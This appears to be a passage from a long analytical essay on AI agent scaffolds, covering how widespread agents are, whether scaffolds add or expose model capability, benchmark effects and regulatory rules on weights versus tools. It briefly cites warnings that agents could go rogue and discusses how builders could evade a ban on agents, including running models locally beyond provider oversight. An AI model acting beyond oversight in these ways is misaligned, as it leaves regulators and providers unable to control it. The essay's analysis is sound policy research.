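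But stars measure attention, and Auto-GPT collected many of them while failing at most of what people asked it to do. No comparable figure exists for how often OpenClaw completes a task. Its 600 contributors and the businesses that sell hosting for it suggest that many people found it useful, and it ran on far better models than those of 2023. Experts quoted by Fortune warned that such agents make too many errors, could go rogue and are vulnerable to malicious software.

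### How many agents run on another company's model

Commercial products are a better test of how common the practice has become, since hobby projects might be exceptional. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be general-purpose, need little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer. Auto-GPT was among the 95 initial candidates but not the final 30.

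The AI Agent Index reports that only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models, and that most of the other agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. It gives no exact count of agents that run on another company's model, but the product list on its website allows an estimate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of the 30 agents, and Chinese developers make five. The remaining 15, half the total, come from companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce, Perplexity and Zapier. The estimate is rough because a few of those companies, including IBM and Writer, also train language models.

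For nine of the 30 agents, the customer can choose between models from different providers, so the model is a replaceable part, as it was in Martin's program.

Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user can only watch. One of their case studies is Breeze, a product from the business software company HubSpot that runs only on OpenAI's models. A Breeze agent operates at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is designing it. It can reach level 5 once the customer deploys it to start automatically, for example when a record changes. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but the customer can change that. OpenAI trained the model, HubSpot wrote the software, and the customer, a third company, decided how much the agent may do alone.

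Because of this division of labour, Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers "false assurance". Developers had published safety documentation specific to the agent, rather than the model inside it, for only four of the 30 agents.

### How much autonomy depends on the user and the product

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the model provider Anthropic analysed about a million tool calls by customers' agents, along with sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. It concluded that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and that tests before release therefore can't fully describe it. Anthropic did not calculate how much each contributes, but several of the paper's figures show that the user and the product matter a great deal.

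Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Cautious users may be quicker to leave the product, which could explain some of that difference. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between Claude Code starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

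Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused jumps when Anthropic released them. This suggests that users were also giving the agent harder tasks and more freedom, and that the product was improving.

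For customers' own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls overall, including 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. This fits Gwern's argument about delay, since approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and when the researchers checked a sample, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. They therefore treat the figures for human involvement as upper limits.

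So people add autonomy to models, but usually less than the models could handle. The study covers one company's models, and its findings on experience come from a coding product, where users can test results before relying on them.

### Would the same thing happen under a ban?

A defender of tool-only rules can accept this history but deny that it settles the matter, because every case comes from a market that rewards agents. The developers of the models are now among the main suppliers of agents. Three of them make ten of the 30 products in the Index, and a later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code covers about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. None of this shows what would happen if agents were illegal and governments enforced the law. Large companies would stop selling them, and providers could cut off customers who built their own. Gwern concedes that legal regulation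 "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them would remain.

The reply is right that a ban would limit how many agents there were, since Salesforce would not sell a banned product and few people would break the law to run one. It is less convincing that a ban would stop everyone from building them. Richards and Steinberger gave their programs away, and a ban would not make the technical work harder. A provider would also have trouble finding offenders from its own records, since Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of a customer's separate requests belong to the same agent. If the model runs on the user's own machine, no provider can cut the user off. How much a few illegal agents would matter depends on how capable they were.

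The reply is strongest here because, by the time of OpenClaw, developers were giving their models agent training and selling agents themselves, so OpenClaw's builders started from models already suited to the work. A strict tool-only rule would forbid that training. Auto-GPT, in which outsiders added a loop to a model sold mainly for answering questions, is closer to what would happen under such a rule, and it mostly failed. But it ran on GPT-4, which was much weaker than the models of 2026, so we can't infer from its failure how a stronger model without agent training would do.

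The reply also depends on a ban that covers more than model weights. Under a weights-only rule, Richards could still have published Auto-GPT, and HubSpot's customers could still have switched off approval.

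## In theory, does the surrounding software add capability or expose it?

Suppose an inspector tests a model, finds it cannot do a dangerous task, and approves it. A customer then puts the model in a scaffold, and the resulting agent can do the task. If the scaffold exposed an ability that the weights already held, a more thorough inspector might have found it. If the scaffold added the ability, the inspector could not have found it by testing the model alone.

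Whether the surrounding software adds capability or exposes it depends on what "capability" means. Martin the shopkeeper knows long multiplication, but he can multiply two 50-digit numbers only on paper, because in his head he loses track of the intermediate results. He learns nothing from the paper, so his skill is the same as before, but with it he can work out a much wider range of sums and finish more of them in an afternoon.

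An AI system's *computational power* is the set of functions it could compute given enough time. Its *skill*, which here includes knowledge, is what training has put into the weights. Its *performance* is what the running system gets done with its actual tools, time and money. A scaffold can greatly change computational power and performance without changing skill.

### Computational power: what an external memory adds

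A language model on its own has limited computational power because its context window has a maximum size, for example 4,096 tokens, so only a finite number of different texts fit in it. If the model always chooses the most likely next token, each of those texts has one fixed output, and the model is equivalent to a lookup table. It is therefore also equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. No finite automaton can check whether every bracket has a partner in a text of any length, because with enough open brackets it runs out of states to count them.

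A *Turing machine* adds an unlimited tape to this kind of finite controller. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell of the tape, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and enters its next state. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. Under the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, a universal machine can carry out any algorithm.

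Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing language model can reach this level with the help of an external memory. He used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to imitate a universal machine called U₁₅,₂, which has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. The memory stores the contents of the tape, the current position on it, and one prompt for each of the 15 states. A short program then repeats three steps:

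1. It fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. It searches the output for instructions such as "store 1 here" or "move right" (written in a compact code) and carries them out in the memory.

When U₁₅,₂ is in state A and reads 0, for example, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B. If it reads 1 instead, it writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. The prompt contains both alternatives and some worked examples, and the model only has to output the alternative that matches the symbol.

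This narrow job made an exact proof possible. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for either symbol, so the model receives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the correct output each time. Given those outputs, if the memory matches the tape before a round, it also matches afterwards, so the system imitates U₁₅,₂ on inputs of any length, with no change to the weights.

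The scaffold therefore adds computational power that the model lacks. But the external program also searches text, looks up positions and updates a counter, so perhaps the program did the computing. Schuurmans had tried to rule this out by limiting the code between the model and the memory to operations that a finite automaton could perform. A year later, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) accepted that the parsing code weakened the earlier result, and they removed that code.

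Their new system keeps its data in one line of text. Each call sends the model a fixed prompt that lists the rules, followed by two neighbouring symbols from the text, starting with the first two. The model's output goes on the end of the text, and the next call uses the pair that starts one symbol further along. This is a *Lag system*, a type of computer known since 1963 to be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues converted U₁₅,₂ into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one. Without them the text could never grow, and the system would not be universal.

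The 2024 result answers the objection about parsing, but the model still needs a scaffold to be universal. Something outside the weights has to store a text that may grow without limit, move along it and call the model again. That takes less code than Martin's ordering program, but the model can't supply the unlimited memory itself, and without that memory it is a finite automaton.

### Why universality says little about skill

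These proofs allow unlimited time, and the 2024 system needs a lot of it. If the text has *n* symbols, moving the imitated machine one cell to the left takes 2*n* calls, and moving it one cell to the right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

Systems much simpler than Gemini are also universal. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which chooses each symbol by looking up the previous three in a table, can imitate any Turing machine if it runs in the same way. We would still not expect such a model to give Anna sensible advice about trains.

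The network itself doesn't even need training to apply the rules. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) first shortened the list of rules to 1,857. They then took networks with fixed random weights and trained only an encoder and a decoder to translate between the symbols in the rules and the networks' inputs and outputs. Networks above a certain size applied all the rules correctly, though they needed the trained encoder and decoder to do so. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training does not give a language model its computational power, but improves its "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the desired computation.

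The models in the original experiment were hard to program. Schuurmans reports that some models failed, that he had to work hard on the prompts, and that he could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so he had to rewrite them without the "otherwise". A model that struggles with such an instruction can be part of a universal computer and still be useless as an agent.

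A universal machine also needs a program. It can't play chess until somebody writes a chess program and puts it on the tape, and the skill is in that program. An old laptop is universal too, apart from its limited memory, but it can't buy Anna's ticket until someone installs the right software. A rule prohibiting models that become universal when someone adds memory would probably cover almost every language model, including untrained ones, so it would not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

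### Skill: the frozen-weight ceiling

An inspector would do better to ask how much any scaffold could get out of a given set of weights. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop. Sharper tools let the same hands do more, but changing the workshop doesn't make the hands more dexterous. They argue that frozen weights therefore limit the quality an agent can reach, however much it improves its scaffold.

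Their argument concerns an agent that revises its own work round after round and can also rewrite its own scaffold. It depends on two assumptions:

- **Expandability.** Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of results within the agent's reach, without any change to the weights.
- **An ultimate ceiling.** For weights θ there is a quality *V*\*(θ) that no result can exceed, under any scaffold that the model can construct.

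The derivation is short. Let *V*₀ be the quality of the first draft, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that round *t* raises the expected quality by at least η*ₜ*, a positive amount. After *T* rounds, the expected quality is at least *V*₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … + η*ₜ*, with the last term taken at *t* = *T*. By the ceiling assumption, it is also at most *V*\*(θ). Therefore

η₁ + η₂ + … + η*ₜ* ≤ *V*\*(θ) − *V*₀

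however many rounds there are. If positive amounts never add up to more than a fixed total, they must shrink towards zero. For example, if the first draft scores 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.9, all future gains together come to at most 0.5, so at most ten rounds can gain 0.05 or more. An agent that kept gaining 0.05 per round would eventually pass the ceiling, which the assumption forbids. To get past it, someone would have to change the weights or the model's architecture.

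That derivation doesn't depend on expandability, but expandability affects what happens below the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of a coding agent stuck on a software test that sometimes fails for no good reason. The agent writes a small script to isolate the test and keeps it for later rounds. The script lets it check repairs that it couldn't check before, so its progress may speed up suddenly even though the weights haven't changed. They conclude that frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour on the way to it, and that auditors should also track changes to the scaffold.

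The algebra is sound, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. But the result depends almost entirely on its two assumptions, which Lean can't confirm. Quality can't exceed 1 by definition, so every agent trivially has a ceiling. The second assumption only matters if *V*\*(θ) is below 1 for tasks that people care about. Nobody has measured *V*\*(θ) or expandability in the required sense, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe both assumptions as unproven.

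They also describe an experiment that could test the idea, but they did not run it. It would give the same model four scaffolds in turn: one without tools, one that can run software tests, one that can also search code, and one that can also write new tools and keep them. The researchers would record the gain per round on a fixed set of tasks and the share of those tasks that the agent solves at least once in many tries. It would support expandability if the agent solved tasks with a richer scaffold that it never solved with a simpler one, and count against it if the share stayed the same across all four.

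The data they did collect are much weaker evidence. They ran mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold of about 100 lines, for up to four rounds on 55 software faults. With the stronger of two Claude models, the average gain fell from 0.156 in the first round of revision to 0.068 and then 0.029. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but the average included tasks the agent had already solved, which could gain nothing more, and the unsolved tasks were harder. In a separate comparison of real programming sessions, the amount of code changed also fell over time, even for human programmers before AI tools. These diminishing returns therefore don't show that the weights imposed a limit.

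### A scaffold that contains the skill

A chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, can be used to test whether a model's own skill limits what the whole system can do. Suppose Anna connects a language model that plays chess badly to a free engine that plays better than any human. On each turn the model outputs a request to consult the engine, her code runs the engine, and the model copies the engine's move. The system now plays as well as the engine, although the model's weights contain almost no skill at chess. It would play equally well with any other model that can request a move and copy it correctly.

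If the ceiling is the best result that any scaffold could get from the weights, then nearly every language model has the same ceiling at chess, because a scaffold can include the best chess engine. That ceiling measures the engine's strength rather than the model's, and it would rise whenever somebody released a better engine, even if the model had not changed.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues avoid this result by counting only scaffolds that the model itself can construct, which excludes Anna's because she built it. This makes the ceiling assumption more plausible, but it also excludes the scaffolds that matter most to the argument against weights-only rules. In those, people like Martin's programmer or the makers of OpenClaw write the code and choose the tools, and the frozen-weight ceiling doesn't limit what they can add.

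The restriction is also hard to apply to an agent with a command line and a network connection, which could download a chess engine with one command. If downloading counts as constructing, the ceiling depends on what other people have put online. If it doesn't, the agent might still write its own engine, using the knowledge of programming and chess in its weights. The scaffold would then contain chess skill that came from the model's skill at programming.

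Anna's system is no evidence that her model is dangerous, because the engine played just as well before she connected the model to it. One way to test what the weights contribute is to keep the scaffold and swap in a much weaker model. Anna's system would play chess just as well, but in Martin's shop a weak model might order 200 boxes of tea, or order from Harlow again after Harlow had run out.

Other tools have little ability of their own but carry out whatever the model writes. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) formally proves that a tool such as a code interpreter, which runs programs, strictly enlarges the set of texts that a model can generate with more than zero probability. Taken literally, this is a weak test of ability, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. The paper also argues, more practically, that even where a model could solve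 a problem by writing out every step, doing so may take an infeasible number of tokens.

In the Collatz run by mini-SWE-agent, for example, the agent's short program took about a second to handle sequences that contain more than 100 million terms in total. A model would need at least 100 million tokens to write them all out, and one mistake could spoil the answer. The method would come from the model's weights either way, but it is practical only with an interpreter.

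### Performance: asking the same question 100 times

A scaffold can also improve performance without any new tool, by calling the model again with the same question. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 2% of tries, and the tries are independent. The probability that all of 100 tries fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

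The model is no more skilled than before, since each try still has a 2% chance of success. In this sense the scaffold exposes an ability that was already there. But an inspector could easily miss it, because the chance of seeing at least one success in ten tries is only about 18%.

The 87% is also only the chance that at least one of the 100 answers is correct. On average, two will be correct and 98 wrong, so if the code picks one at random, the chance of success is 2% again. To benefit from the extra tries, the scaffold needs a *checker*, something that can recognise a correct answer.

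The checker has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose 2% of answers are correct, and the checker accepts all of those but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Each try then has a 0.02 chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.049), or about 29%. That is far better than 2%, but most accepted answers are still wrong.

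Some kinds of work have good checkers. A programmer can run tests on software, although the tests may miss a fault. Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof. But *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) points out that passing such a check does not show that someone translated the original problem into formal language correctly. Lean might therefore accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. For someone trying to guess a password, the login page is a free and nearly perfect checker, which is why many websites limit the number of tries. Martin has no comparable way to check whether a new line of tea will sell in his village. He could order it and find out, but he can't afford to do that 100 times.

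Without a checker, the code could take a vote among the answers. This works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, and two correct answers out of 100 will usually lose if many of the wrong ones agree. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents, all built on two Claude models, on 55 software faults to see how often they failed together. On at least one fault, all 30 agents failed. A majority failed on 23 of the 55, so a majority vote would have got those 23 wrong. They add that agents built on models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but they did not test this.

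Shared mistakes also undermine the 87% figure, because the calculation assumes that tries are independent. A model might score 2% on a set of problems because it always solves one problem in 50 and never solves the other 49. It would then still score 2% with 100 tries per problem. To predict what more tries will achieve, an inspector has to know how the successes are spread across problems, which an average score doesn't show.

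Extra tries also differ from retraining, although both use extra computation. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish searching for answers with fixed weights from adjusting the weights while the system is in use. Adjusting the weights can raise the model's ceiling. A repeat inspection could at least detect that the weights had changed, but it would miss extra tries or a rewritten scaffold, because neither alters the weights.

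### Dividing the credit

| Part | Computational power | Skill | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fixed output for each of finitely many inputs | Most of the general knowledge and judgment | The chance that a single try succeeds |
| Code | Unlimited memory, if storage is unlimited, and so any algorithm | Any method that the programmer wrote into it | Results carry over from one call to the next |
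| Tools | Nothing further once the memory is unlimited | Their own special skill, such as a chess engine's | Fast, exact calculation and access to the outside world |
| Extra computation | No new functions, only time to finish | None while the weights stay fixed | More chances to find a rare success, which a checker must then recognise |

The table shows what each part contributes, but those contributions can't be turned into percentages. Neither Martin's model nor his code places any orders without the other, so it makes no sense to say that each did half the work. A comparison can measure how much the results change when only one part is replaced. The size of that change depends on the other parts. A better model would improve Martin's ordering but make no difference to Anna's chess.

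The model and the scaffold also change at different speeds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes updating the weights as slower, with more stable gains that apply across many tasks, and updating the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. One experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite suggests that the benefit of a more ambitious scaffold depends on the model inside it. When researchers let the model design its own improvement process, a strong model did better than with fixed procedures, but a medium one did worse. An agent that fails at a task today may therefore succeed with a later model or a new scaffold.

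## How much does the surrounding software change measured performance?

Published results seem to contradict each other. Some researchers find that changing the scaffold hardly affects how many tasks an agent completes, while others report gains of half or more. They disagree partly because they run two different experiments. Martin could replace his ordering program with a more polished one and see which keeps the shelf better stocked. Or he could compare his program with asking the model once and acting on its answer. Swapping programs would help him choose between them, but a tool-only rule would take away both, so only the comparison with a single call bears directly on the rule.

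### Swapping one working scaffold for another

Researchers who swap one working scaffold for another usually find small differences, and chance can explain many of them. An agent may fix a bug on one run and fail to fix it on the next, because the model's outputs vary. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) accounted for this by comparing the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same setup.

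They ran seven models in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, and the open-source agent OpenCode. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults checked by human reviewers. On the 45 hardest faults, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, from success to failure or the reverse. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

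These changes mostly cancelled out. On the easier faults, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average across four models, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. On the hardest faults, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did no better with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, than with the other two. It repaired 36, 37 and 36 of them in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

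METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reached a similar result in February 2026. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. Triframe uses some model calls to propose several actions and others to rate them, then carries out the highest-rated action. To find out whether the model developers' own products would improve its results, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

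Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significantly longer time horizon than the software METR compared it with. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR points out that people usually check in on these products as they work, whereas its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, as if a user were present.

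In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in three scaffolds on 642 longer programming tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, differences between models for 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. The best and worst scaffolds were less than 2 points apart for two of the models and 7.5 points apart for the third, Inkling.

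The 0.3% figure is easy to overinterpret. Every combination of model and scaffold solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so there was little variation for either to explain. The figure also comes from comparing three scaffolds that all worked.

On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, scores varied more with the model than with the scaffold. They ranged over 4.9 points when five scaffolds ran the same model, and over 16.8 points when twelve models ran in the same scaffold. Liu and Han, who report these figures, warn that most of them come from single runs. The two ranges also aren't strictly comparable, because twelve scores will tend to spread further than five.

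Small samples can hide real effects as well as create false ones. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Their larger set of tasks could reliably detect differences of about 5 points. The evidence therefore suggests that working scaffolds usually score within a few points of each other, but it doesn't show that they are equally good.

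### Why some differences are large

A scaffold can greatly affect performance when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a Qwen model 169 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and a context window of only 20,480 tokens, which file contents and test results quickly fill. One version of the scaffold sent the whole record with each call and stopped when the record no longer fit. The other shortened older results as the window filled and warned the model when it kept repeating a failed step. The model fixed 43 bugs with the first version and 72 with the second.

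With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two scaffolds performed almost identically, with the simple one repairing 102 faults and the better one 101. Under the tight limit, the simple scaffold had made 59 fewer repairs than this, and the better scaffold recovered 29 of them, about half. Lewis ran each task only once with each scaffold, but three other models also improved with the better scaffold under the tight limit. The gain came partly from extra work, since the better scaffold continued where the simple one had stopped and so made about twice as many calls.

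Context limits help explain why published scores for the same model can differ so much. *LAGO* (2026) mentions one model whose SWE-bench scores range from 25% to 62% depending on the scaffold and the amount of context. A poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can lower scores even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when the researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when they connected it fully. Comparing that 19.1% with another scaffold's score would mostly measure the quality of the connection.

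Other large differences arise because a model and a scaffold work poorly together. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other scaffolds with one Qwen model, probably because it didn't ask the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. But with a DeepSeek model on the hardest faults, OpenCode did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent, so no single ranking of scaffolds would have predicted both results.

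*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found an even larger gap on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher in one scaffold than in another. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The plain ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool from the two more structured ones, so the gap doesn't come only from how each scaffold organised the work.

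More elaborate software can also make results worse. *LOCA-bench* (2026) reports that, on tasks with very long records, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside Anthropic's agent framework than without it. The framework seemed to lead the model to start many helper agents. On some tasks, the model didn't give them the tools they needed, and it wasted a lot of context before having to do the work itself.

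A much larger difference appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports a score of 62.7% with its standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. It uses the 62.7% score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models. Context limits and a better fit between model and scaffold could both have contributed to the difference, but the two scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

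Experiments with earlier OpenAI models suggest how a scaffold can help on these games. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, compared a general agent with one organised specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent scored higher, although it had no extra rules or solutions. He then changed the general agent so that a short program restarted the game after a loss, instead of leaving that decision to the model. This change alone closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. The program followed an instruction that the model already had but did not use reliably.

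Scaffolds often differ more in cost than in accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed public results for 18 models and found cases where changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper to achieve. They estimate that this saving equals roughly two years of ordinary price reductions.

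After adjusting for price, Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, which seems to contradict Dan and colleagues. But stronger models usually cost more to run, so the adjustment probably removed part of their advantage. Many of the scaffolds Gundlach and colleagues studied were also designed for the benchmark on which they were tested, whereas Dan and colleagues used three general coding scaffolds.

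Such savings matter for a weights-only rule because a scaffold that makes an agent 100 times cheaper could let far more people afford it, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

### One call against a loop

Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds with another working scaffold. They acknowledge that many would have looked far better compared with a model without tools. That second comparison is the one that matters for a tool-only rule, but fewer researchers have made it.

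Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) provided an early example when they introduced SWE-agent, the predecessor of mini-SWE-agent. On the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 software faults, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 1.3% when it had to produce each repair in one call from files that a search had selected, and 12.5% when it ran in SWE-agent. On a smaller set of 300 faults, it repaired 2.7% with one call, 11% in a loop with only a command line, and 18% in SWE-agent with its special tools. The plain loop accounted for more than half of that improvement.

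Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare such improvements across different kinds of task. Suppose that developers train a model with an amount of computation *C*, and that adding a scaffold raises its score from *p* to *p*\*. Let *C*′ be the amount of training computation that a model would need to score *p*\* without the scaffold. The *compute-equivalent gain* is then

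*C*′/*C*.

If a scaffold helps a model as much as training it with ten times the computation, the gain is 10.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements in their survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation. By their estimates, asking a model to reason step by step was worth more than a ninefold increase on many benchmarks, at about ten times the running cost. An agent called LATS, which explores several possible solutions to short programming problems, was worth more than a tenfold increase compared with simple prompting, but cost about 80 times as much to run.

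These estimates come from other people's published results, and Davidson and colleagues do not have high confidence in any single one. A gain of 10 on programming problems doesn't mean the agent is generally as capable as a model trained with ten times the computation. Several methods in the survey involve further training, which changes the weights, so their gains don't measure what code alone can do. LATS and step-by-step prompting are better examples because they don't change the weights.

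Someone with only a few problems to solve may be able to afford even an 80-fold increase in running costs, since many people can pay for 80 calls to a model. Few organisations can pay for a training run ten times larger than GPT-4's, which used around $50 million of computation according to an estimate cited by Davidson and colleagues.

More recent models still show large gaps between one call and a loop on some tasks:

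| Model | Tasks | One call | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2,294 software faults | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 100 software faults | 0% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 programs for a specialised chip | 6% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 150 programs for a specialised chip | 14% | 20% |

The figures for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, come from Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. They ran the loop with mini-SWE-agent. For the single call, they gave the model every file that the correct repair would change, plus enough other code to fill about 64,000 tokens. The model solved none of the tasks in the single call. Some of its repairs named files that did not exist, and others had the wrong line numbers, so the computer couldn't apply them.

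This comparison puts the single call at a disadvantage. An agent running in a loop can read the code in small parts, and if an edit fails, it receives an error and can try again. A model given only one call can't correct a formatting mistake, so a score of zero doesn't show that it couldn't work out how to repair the faults.

A stronger model with a longer context window can do much better without a loop. In *Putting It All into Context* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified when given large amounts of code directly, without exploring the code step by step. The method still used some software outside the model, since it generated eight repairs for each fault and selected one.

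Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *NKI-Agent*, found the largest gap in the table. They asked models to write small programs, called kernels, for Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers have published little code for these chips, so a model has seen few examples. With one call, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct programs for 9 of 150 tasks. With a loop of up to ten rounds, in which it could compile each program and test it on a real chip, it succeeded on 116. (Compiling translates a program into a form that the chip can run.)

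Tang and colleagues give a typical example. The first attempt, which is all a single call would have produced, calls a function that does not exist, and the compiler's error message names the right one. The second attempt uses that function with data of the wrong shape, and the compiler reports that too. The third compiles but gives wrong numbers, and the fourth passes the test.

The result has weaknesses. Tang and colleagues ran each test only once. They also credit much of the improvement on harder tasks to a better prompt, which the single calls may not have had. In a smaller test with another model, five rounds without tools did no better than one call, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that model saw the compiler's errors. Even so, better prompting would need to have a very large effect to explain a difference of 71 points.

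The small Qwen model in the same study gained only 6 points from the loop. On the easiest tasks, its score fell from 34% with one call to 26% with the loop, partly because the agent sometimes changed correct programs in response to irrelevant warnings.

Loops can also fail to improve scores on other kinds of work. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a model trained on SWE-agent's runs was tested on writing single functions, and it needed a limit of 75 steps in a scaffold to match its score without one. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that simple prompts and ReAct loops both averaged 0.56 correct across a range of benchmarks, although some of them required real tools.

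The size of the gap depends largely on whether the task requires information that isn't in the first prompt. A model can often write a single function from its description, but it can't see compiler errors without compiling the code. In the example of Martin's shop, the best single answer to his first call was to count the tea, which didn't change what was on the shelf.

A comparison with a single model call still overstates what a tool-only rule would prevent, because the rule lets people ask more than once. A programmer could compile the model's first attempt, paste the error into a chat window and ask for a correction, repeating the loop by hand. Much of the rise from 6% to 77.3% comes from feedback, which a person can also provide. Without automation, the process would be slower and more expensive.

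### Searching for better scaffolds

If the surrounding code can improve a model's performance this much, a computer might find better code than people have written. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with a simple coding agent and had it modify its own code while the model's weights stayed fixed. Their system tested each new version on programming tasks and saved the working ones to an archive, from which it chose agents to modify next.

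After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of SWE-bench tasks had risen from 20% to 50%. The search had produced better file-editing tools, ways to manage a long context, and a step that generated several solutions and reviewed them. This is good evidence that a model can improve its own scaffold, and that an inspector who tested the model only in the original scaffold would have greatly underestimated the agent.

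It is weaker evidence that such searches can go far beyond what people can build. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Starace cites other researchers who reported 33% for that model with little effort and 62.2% with a lot. The tasks were not identical, but the search's improvements seem to fall within the range that human programmers had already reached.

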